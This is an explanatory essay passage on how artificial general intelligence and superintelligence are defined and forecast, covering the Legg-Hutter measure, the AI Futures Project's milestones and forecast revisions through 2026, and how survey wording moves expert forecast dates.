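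There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, with each extra bit of complexity halving the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but an intelligence test would mark that answer wrong. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, agents likewise score higher if they assume that simpler explanations are more likely to be right.

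An example with three environments shows how the measure treats specialists. A specialist gets a perfect score in the most complex environment and zero in the other two, while a generalist gets half the maximum score in all three.

| Complexity in bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Υ** | | **0.001** | **0.079** |

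The generalist scores about 80 times as much as the specialist, partly because of its breadth and partly because the specialist's field is complex. A realistic simulation of a chemistry laboratory would take far more than ten bits to describe. At 1,000 bits, its weight would be a decimal point followed by 301 zeros before the first nonzero digit, so becoming the best chemist in history would hardly change an agent's score.

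This seems absurd if the score summarizes what a system can do, but it makes more sense if the score measures how well a system learns, because an agent that could master chemistry from scratch would also do well in many simpler environments. Genewein and colleagues likewise note that the right comparison is between learning methods rather than finished models.

### AIXI, the top of the scale

AIXI, an agent Hutter described before the measure existed, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it updates those probabilities and chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward across the environments that remain possible. It explores when it expects the information to be useful later, and stops exploring when it has learned enough.

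AIXI is the best agent on average, but not in every environment. A specialised method may beat it on a particular set of tests, but if both have the same training data, AIXI is certain to overtake the specialist eventually as the set becomes broader. This makes precise the idea that specialists can win in their own field while generalists win overall, though only for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

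Genewein and colleagues use the measure to treat intelligence as a continuum. Human-level AGI is somewhere on it, ASI is well above that, and AIXI, which they also call universal AI, is the known endpoint at the top. An agent can approach AIXI but never reach it, and can improve gradually without having to cross any natural boundary.

Nobody can build AIXI or calculate anyone's score, though. Finding K(μ) requires knowing that no shorter program produces the same description. Some shorter programs will still be running however long one waits, and no general method can determine whether they will ever finish. Programmers can write approximations to AIXI that improve with more computing power, but the straightforward ones need rapidly growing amounts of it for each modest improvement. A well-known approximation from 2011, by Joel Veness and colleagues, learned to play tic-tac-toe and a simplified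 Pac-Man.

The measure also can't set a threshold for AGI or ASI, because nobody knows what the median human or 30,000 experts would score. Genewein and colleagues say that they don't use the score literally, and their actual threshold depends on a comparison with people.

The position of AIXI also provides little evidence about whether a machine that obeys the laws of physics can get far beyond the best human groups. It shows that there is a theoretical maximum, but AIXI has unlimited computing power. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, mainly because digital systems can run faster, copy themselves exactly and share what they learn.

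### Experts at everything

The middle case from the introduction, a system that performs at expert level but not above it across a broad set of tasks, falls between the median human and the 30,000 experts. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system is arguably a kind of superintelligence.

There is a good case for that. A person can be an expert in one field, such as chemistry or tax law, and very occasionally in two, but never in hundreds. No individual could therefore equal the system overall, even if it only equalled a human expert at each task. The system might also do better than human experts on problems that span several fields. In a dispute over a drug patent, a chemist and a lawyer have to explain things to each other, while the system would already understand both the chemistry and the law.

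Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described something similar in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it "powerful AI", partly because he disliked the term AGI, and summarized it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work independently on a task for days or weeks. It would think at 10 to 100 times human speed, and its owner could run millions of copies.

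One copy of powerful AI is a little above the middle case, since it is smarter than leading experts and not just their equal. Its fields are fewer, though, because "most relevant fields" is weaker than "virtually all tasks". The data centre as a whole is another matter. A million copies at ten times human speed would do

1,000,000 copies × 10 = 10 million expert-years of work in one year

Even with Amodei's lowest figures, this is about 33 times the threshold's 300,000 expert-years. Genewein and colleagues allow an ASI to consist of millions of copies, so on these numbers Amodei's data centre could be an ASI in most fields, although no single copy is one.

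The result depends on how well the copies work together. Diminishing returns alone would not change it much, because they affect human groups too. If a group's output grew with the square root of its size, a million copies would still produce almost six times as much as 30,000 people, before counting the copies' greater speed. If extra researchers added nothing, the copies' only advantages would be their speed and whatever lead each one had over a human expert.

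Copies could also gain less than people do from working in large numbers. A million copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, whereas thirty thousand human experts have different teachers, habits and prejudices. A developer could train some copies as specialists, which Genewein and colleagues consider easy to do at scale, but they also say the behaviour of large groups of AI agents is poorly understood. If copying works badly, the world could have expert-level AI in every field for years without having superintelligence. If it works well, this middle case won't last long, because anyone with an expert-level system and enough computers could turn it into an ASI.

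### How much is "virtually all"?

Almost every definition since Bostrom's uses "virtually all" or a similar phrase without giving a number, so it could mean 90% of domains or 99%. The percentage also depends on how finely someone divides the domains, a problem that tests for AGI share. Some domains also matter much more than others. A system that was superhuman at everything except wine tasting would still be a superintelligence for practical purposes, but one that couldn't form new memories would struggle with any project that lasted a year.

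Requiring superiority in *all* domains, as Good did, doesn't avoid the problem, because some tasks limit how well anyone can do. Two careful players will always draw at tic-tac-toe, so no machine can greatly outperform a sensible adult at it. The same is true of adding two small numbers.

*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) offers a precise alternative based on games, meaning any situations where choices affect one another. A general AI is superhuman if it outperforms a representative human player in at least one game, is never outperformed in any, and experts never judge its play to be below the human average. This works for tic-tac-toe, since a draw is enough. But few people would draw the line where this definition does, because it includes a system that wins at one game and draws at all the others, and excludes one that is far ahead in a thousand games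 and slightly behind in one.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests defining intelligence as the ability to work out a realistic set of possibilities before making a decision, rather than by a list of tasks. A doctor who never considers a rare disease can't choose the right treatment for it, however good their calculations are. The paper concedes that this definition is still vague, because someone has to decide which possibilities count as realistic.

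"Domains of interest" is also vague because it doesn't specify whose interest counts. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI to do useful tasks that humans can't, and see no need for it to master everything humans can do. A system built this way could be immensely valuable without meeting Bostrom's definition.

Genewein and colleagues reply that a continuum needs no sharp line. People can talk sensibly about tall buildings without agreeing on a minimum height, and researchers can study how AI might get from the median human to far beyond 30,000 experts without knowing exactly where ASI begins, as long as the two levels are far apart. This is a good answer for their purpose, which is to examine the routes and obstacles between the two levels.

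It works less well for comparing real systems. Buildings have a single height, but two AI systems may each be better than the other in different fields. The Legg-Hutter measure would rank them in principle by giving each field a weight. Those weights depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. If a change of language shortens an environment's description by 20 bits, that environment counts about a million times as much. In theory, a change of language can alter description lengths only by a limited amount, so Legg and Hutter regard complexity as nearly independent of the language. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice. Using the measure therefore means arguing about how much each field counts instead of which fields to include.

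A continuum doesn't help someone who needs a yes-or-no answer. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* cites press reports from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had signed an agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit is an odd way to measure intelligence, but accountants can check whether systems have met the threshold.

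## AI researchers as a milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecasts

Forecasters also need milestones that are clearly either reached or not, because they have to put dates on them. For this reason, the AI Futures Project, a research group run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, mostly avoids the term AGI. It forecasts a series of more precisely defined systems, several of which specialize in AI research. The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which such specialized systems build a superintelligence by the end of 2027.

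### The milestones of April 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, defined four milestones for the scenario. "Compute" in the table means computing power.

| Milestone | Breadth | Level and yardstick | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Coding for AI research | The company's best coder | 30 times as fast, with 30 agents for every human researcher, on 5% of the company's compute |
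| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | All of AI research | The best human AI researcher | 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | All of AI research | Above the best researcher by twice the gap between the company's median and best researchers | The same as for SAR |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task | Above the best professional by twice the gap between the median and best professionals in the field | Roughly the same as for SAR |

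The definition of a superhuman coder is unusual in including conditions on speed and cost. A company with 100 researchers would need to be able to run 3,000 agents, each finishing tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's best coder takes. A program that only matched the best engineer in skill, speed and cost would not qualify, though it would be at least Virtuoso in Morris and colleagues' grid.

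The coder only has to carry out experiments, not choose them. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) expected the first such coder to have at least the judgement of a median researcher at a leading company, but their definition does not require it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the "twice the gap" condition in multiples. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the SIAR's work has to be worth 16 times the best researcher's.

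### The milestones of December 2025

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) dropped the factors of 30 and added a milestone for general expertise, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Milestone | Breadth | Level and yardstick | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | All coding at an AI company | As productive alone as the company's human coders working without AI | 5% of the company's compute |
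| SAR | All of AI research | Judgement as good as if every researcher at the company matched the best one | 1% of compute, plus the AC's 5% for coding |
| SIAR | All of AI research | Above the best researcher by twice the gap between median and best | The same as for SAR |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good as top human experts | Able to do any 10% of US remote jobs on half the country's AI compute |
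| ASI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Above the best human by twice the gap between the median professional and the best | None beyond the resources of a large technology company |

The group now measures the gaps in standard deviations. If a company's best researcher is 2.5 standard deviations above its median, about what one would expect of the best person in 160, an SIAR would be 7.5 above it. Only one person in about 30 trillion would reach that level. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so the definition is exact but can't be checked against real people, and the group asks readers to imagine drawing researchers from parallel Earths.

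TED-AI is easier to test. It must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. This replaces "virtually all" with a specific percentage but leaves out work that people can't do remotely. TED-AI corresponds to the expert at everything in the previous section, and the AI Futures Project reserves "ASI" for something well beyond it.

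The definition of AC has a different weakness. The AI Futures Project often describes it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In a discussion on the group's site, a reader objected that no company faces this choice and that either option might ruin the company. The group accepted the criticism and asked for a better idea.

### From automated coding to ASI

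An AI system that does AI research could set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described, because its work is making better AI. The chemistry system from the introduction could transform chemistry without changing AI. The AI Futures Project expects the explosion to happen in three stages.

In the first, AI takes over the coding. Researchers choose an experiment, write the code, run it, study the result and choose the next one. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that superhuman coders would make the coding about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast, because the experiments still take time to run. If coding took half of a team's time and nothing else changed, making it 100 times as fast would not quite double the team's pace. They reached five by also counting the ways a company could reorganise its work once code took almost no time to write.

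Once code takes little effort to produce, the number of experiments a company can run depends mainly on its compute. The best remaining way to speed up research is to choose better experiments and learn more from each, a skill the group calls "research taste". In the second stage, AI improves at this skill until it matches the best human researcher. It is then an SAR, and the company no longer needs human researchers.

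In the third stage, the SAR finds better algorithms, which produce a more capable AI from the same compute. That AI has better research taste, so it finds further improvements sooner. If the gains are large enough, the process continues through SIAR and TED-AI to ASI.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step would take human researchers with a fixed amount of compute, then how much AI would speed it up.

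| Step | Time with humans only | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Gap between median dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 5 months |

At 250 times human speed, 95 years of research takes less than five months. But the 95-year figure is little more than a guess, with an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years. If superhuman coders arrived in March 2027, the median date for ASI was April 2028, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100.

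Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be an SAR, or close to it. They gave a 55% chance that it would only need new kinds of training, some of them expensive, and a 30% chance that there would be a scientific obstacle. Training that works for coding might not work for research, because checking whether a piece of research matters is much harder than checking whether code passes its tests.

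### What sets the pace

The December 2025 model focuses on whether the feedback gets stronger or weaker. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research, then doubles it again, and so on. The ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's is called *b*. If *b* is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *b* | Time for ten doublings |
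|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2 years |
| 1.0 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 26 years |

The scenario's original model had a *b* of about 0.7. For the new model, the AI Futures Project derived *b* from three estimates: how much more the best researcher gets out of each experiment than the median one, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly good ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median estimates, *b* is 1.2. At that value, better taste alone would produce ever slower progress, and ASI would also depend on more compute. In 38% of simulations *b* was below 1, and in 17% it was below 0.7. The simulated outcomes therefore range from ASI within months of SAR to an intelligence explosion that stalls until the company gets more chips.

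A modest difference in one of these estimates can change the forecast a lot. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. According to Lifland, using 2.1 in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the time from AC to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years.

The model also does not include AI that designs and builds chips. Including it would make a very slow transition less likely. Until August 2026, the model also left out the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. Adding this delay made the fastest transitions rarer.

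### The forecasts up to August 2026

The table gives the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland chose after adjusting the model's results for things it leaves out.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |

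Both medians in the top row are later than March 2027, when superhuman coders arrive in the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, not their median.

The December 2025 delay came mostly from corrections to the model rather than disappointing progress. With Lifland's estimates, the model's date for a superhuman coder moved back by up to five years. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, and a programming error had inflated the speed-up from partly automated research. In one example, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87.

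The same update gave a slower transition from AC to ASI. Lifland's version of the model had a 43% chance of ASI within three years of AC, so its median was over three years. Lifland raised this chance to 60%, mainly to allow for automated chip-making and wider economic automation, and gave a 30% chance of ASI within one year. Lifland's own median was therefore about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about a year and a half.

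In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as they had expected. At that pace, the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that by the group's own estimate AI was providing only 17% of the predicted boost to research. This objection was serious because the scenario's whole mechanism depends on that boost, but part of the shortfall arose because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

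By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved the median forecasts for AC earlier again, Kokotajlo's by more than a year and Lifland's by a similar amount.

The two forecasters disagreed about what an AC has to do. The model relied on the "time horizon" measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. For AC, Kokotajlo required an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person one year, and Lifland on tasks that take 125 years. The difference is about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. It moved the model's date by only 14 months because the model assumes that later doublings get easier.

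This uncertainty led Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, to prefer a different measure, how much AI speeds up software engineers. In the simple version, the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up at AC at 20, which gives

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

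or May 2028. The full model gave an earlier date because automation also accelerates the trend.

The calculation is simple, but the current speed-up is uncertain. A METR study measured a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at 4. Kokotajlo used 2 as a compromise between these estimates.

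Brendan Halstead's first forecast had a median of January 2029. The 80% ranges were still very wide. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. From August, the group's forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically possible, so a government slowdown would not prove the forecasts wrong.

### METR's report and the November revision

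On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, based on internal data and staff interviews. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the main finding was that Anthropic's internal models had been improving by about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests, but from October 2025 improved by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95% range for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

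METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the normal pace gives 1.7, so AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as normal. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts this speedup five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, its probability had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

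Five days after METR's report, all the forecasters in the group thought that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. They used several methods to estimate the date of SAR:

| Method | Median date for SAR |
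|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research taste, continued at the same rate | July or September 2027 |
| The relation between capability scores and research speed-up | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

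The agreement is less convincing than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from one company. The 1.7 figure combines an uncertain measurement of how much Anthropic's progress sped up with a guess about how much of the increase AI caused. If progress was 1.5 times as fast as before and AI caused half of the increase, the figure would be 1.25. METR also concluded that extra training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

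The group's record is a reason for caution about both early and late dates. Within 20 months, it moved its dates years later because of faults in its model, then years earlier because AI was speeding up research more than the corrected model allowed for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought some people were now overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

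### How far AI had automated AI research by late 2026

The largest figures come from informal polls at Anthropic, where staff in October 2026 used emoji reactions to report speed-ups of up to 12 times. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that even a sevenfold speed-up would have absurd consequences. Doubling every researcher's speed is worth more than doubling the number of researchers, because people working in parallel duplicate effort and have to wait for each other. If a sevenfold increase in speed is worth about 49 times as many people, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, but Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree.

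OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep the latest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3, and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. The answer understates the total benefit of AI because GPT-5.2 was already useful for coding. But GPT-5.2 is a reasonable baseline for this purpose, because the acceleration that METR measured began only two months before the model appeared.

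Something other than AI labour may therefore explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli suggests growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments, as distinct from the compute used to train finished models. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. AI may have indirectly caused part of such an increase, since a company has good reason to give researchers more compute when they become more productive. But a company can't keep doubling its supply of chips just because its researchers could use them.

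Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind. Its latest public models had caught up with its rivals', although its reported results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If automated research were already decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. This is weaker evidence, since Anthropic and OpenAI may have better unreleased models.

AI had made progress on research taste as well as coding. Halstead cited unpublished preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an organisation that tests this skill, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans". The tasks had checkable answers, so they probably missed some of what makes a researcher good, such as recognising a question that will matter in three years. An SAR also has to match the best researcher at a leading company, a higher standard than matching an expert.

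OpenAI aimed to build an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. An intern works on questions that someone else has chosen, and by late 2026 coding agents could do a good deal of this work. Whether that meets the target depends on what one expects of an intern, but it is well short of an SAR, which would also choose the questions.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (May 2026) that there was at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. This milestone is close to an SAR but probably a lower standard, since a system might be able to build a successor without being as good as the best human researcher.

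### From AI research to everything else

Even a perfect AI researcher would be a specialist. To become TED-AI, it or its successors would also have to match top experts in law, medicine, architecture and nearly everything else people do at a computer. The AI Futures Project describes the way its model converts research ability into general ability as very rough, so this step is one of the weakest parts of the forecast.

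Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, uses a scale of AI capability whose lower levels measure how much AI speeds up AI research. A "3x" system is as useful to an AI company as having its staff work three times as fast, and a "10x" system as having them work ten times as fast. The higher levels, TED-AI and then "very superhuman" AI, measure breadth instead. Greenblatt later said that full automation of AI research would probably come before TED-AI, because reaching TED-AI also requires fixing weaknesses such as poor vision. For example, a system with poor vision could design excellent training algorithms but misread an architect's drawing.

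However, improving a model's vision is itself AI research, so an SAR could work on it very quickly. The same applies to any other weakness that better algorithms or more practice on a computer would remove.

It applies less well where progress needs information from outside. Tadepalli notes that many people who expect slow progress accept that AI may soon automate AI research but think the next step depends on data from other fields. An SAR could write a training program for hospital managers in an afternoon, but it might need months of results from real hospitals to find out which decisions were good. METR's report doesn't help here, because it covers only AI research, and most of the tests in its index have clear goals and checkable answers.

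The forecasts for SAR and TED-AI can therefore move separately. One forecaster who commented on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected AC sooner and TED-AI later than Lifland did. The group's November forecasts, by contrast, leave little time between SAR and TED-AI. If SAR arrives in the middle of 2027, TED-AI has to follow within about six months to arrive before 2028.

Ege Erdil, another researcher, expects full automation much later than the AI Futures Project does, but still takes an early intelligence explosion seriously. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

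Some of the public disagreement is about what the terms mean. Mowshowitz calls an SAR a form of superintelligence, although it might be expert only in AI research. Tadepalli reads a forecast of TED-AI as a forecast of superintelligence. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article in the magazine Defense One, that experts thought "superintelligent AI" might arrive as soon as 2027. The article appeared a week and a half after the AI Futures Project's November update. The project's headline forecasts that month were for SAR and TED-AI, neither of which is ASI by the project's own definitions.

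## How survey wording moves the forecast date

The AI Futures Project writes long definitions and gives forecast dates from a few people, while survey organisers collect dates from hundreds or thousands of people who have read a definition of only a sentence or two. A small change in that definition can move the forecast date by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey that shows this best. In October 2023 it contacted researchers who had published in six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results.

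The organisers used two questions to ask when AI would surpass people at everything. For "high-level machine intelligence", 1,714 people estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. For "full automation of labor", 774 people estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The organisers told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is an inherent advantage, such as jury service. They assigned the questions at random, so a large difference in the answers should come from the questions rather than the people.

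The table gives the dates at which the combined forecast reached 50%, including those from two earlier surveys. The gap first appeared in the answers of 352 researchers in 2016, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

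The organisers turned each person's estimates into a probability curve and then averaged the curves, so these dates are not a typical respondent's answer. If a quarter of the respondents had answered "never", the rest would have needed to be two-thirds sure, on average, before the combined curve reached 50%.

The gap is puzzling because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. A machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every job, including the work of fitting the tasks together. If T is the number of years until something becomes feasible, then

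T(every occupation) ≤ T(every task)

The respondents put the left-hand side 69 years later than the right.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several explanations. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have ignored the instructions and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, adds in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that people may have imagined humans keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, whatever machines can do.

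The order of the questions may matter more than any of these. Before giving a date for all occupations, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to go. The date for "every occupation" is the date of the slowest one, so it helps to have a slow one in mind. People who answered the task question got no such prompt. An organiser could test this by putting a similar warm-up before the task question. (The jobs that respondents most often named as last were in computing and mathematics, which looks like a poor guess from 2026.)

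A subtler change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents chose the year in which an event would become 50% likely, while the other half gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For "every task", the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. In the 2025 version of the survey paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe a third method, in which they asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own field had covered since they joined it, then extended the trend. This gave a median of 19 years.

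Anyone who wants an early or a late date can therefore find one in the same survey. 80,000 Hours uses 2047 in its summary of what researchers expect. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, a commenter cites 2116 to argue that experts are much more conservative than company bosses. These dates are now mainly of historical interest because the respondents gave them before the first reasoning models appeared.

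### Two lists of tests on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, lists specific tests instead of using words like "every". It has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about general AI. Both include a Turing test, in which judges try to tell from a conversation whether they are talking to a machine.

| "Weakly general" AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a typed Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner silver prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to catch it out |
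| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject of a broad academic exam, and 90% on average |
| Match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

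Specialist systems could meet most of these criteria. On the weaker list, one program could solve the pronoun puzzles, another the mathematics and a third the game, and only the conversation needs much breadth. On the stronger list, a coding system could handle one test and a robot another, but the exam and the long conversation cover many subjects.

Both questions rule out such a bundle by requiring a single unified system that can, for example, explain its answers in one test and report on its progress in another. Ban wanted to draw this distinction with AXI. But a developer could easily meet the requirement technically by training one language model further on the pronoun puzzles, the mathematics and the game. That model would not necessarily be any better at anything else.

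Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) reported a claim by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, that AI had passed three of the four weaker tests, all but the Atari game. The three passes came from three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, so they do not show that any one system met all three criteria. The limit on SAT exams is also hard to check, because companies rarely publish their training data. A forecaster could reasonably give a late date for "weakly general" AI because of that rule alone.

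In 2024 the median forecasts were about 2027 for the weaker list and 2032 for the stronger one. According to 80,000 Hours, the stronger list's median was 2033 in February 2026, up from 2031 a year earlier. 80,000 Hours thinks this definition is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other areas of AI, and too loose because it leaves out long independent projects and new scientific ideas. A system could therefore pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

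Even with the same wording, forecasts depend on who is asked. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 25% chance that AI would meet the stronger Metaculus definition by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a forecasting group with more interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so the people were not the only difference. Answers to the AI Impacts wording also vary with the group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of 421 volunteers, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and its social media account, expected machines to be better and cheaper at every task by 2030.

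### The expert panel's eighth wave

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same people, which Sarma and colleagues think may help separate real changes of mind from noise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

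The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the institute published the results in June. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
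- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The first condition requires reaching the "Expert" threshold in Morris and colleagues' grid. A footnote in the same article describes a harder milestone, exceeding "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That milestone is closer to the grid's top level, Superhuman.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

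The "if" is easy to miss. Treating the experts' medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI is

- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057. A headline could give that date, or it could give 2050 if it leaves out the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century.

The panel's 2050 forecast and the AI Impacts survey's 2047 forecast use different definitions, so the later date doesn't show that experts had become more cautious. The panel's definition is easier to meet in some ways, since it leaves out physical work and one task in ten and allows AI to cost more than people. It is harder in other ways, since the system has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, it has to be on sale, and most of the panel has to agree that it is AGI. The last requirement could add years, since there was little agreement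 when Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

The institute measured the change since 2025 with a different question, about AI's impact on society by 2040. On the question's scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over about nine months, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. The panel came to expect a somewhat larger impact, but these forecasts do not show whether or how far its date for AGI moved.

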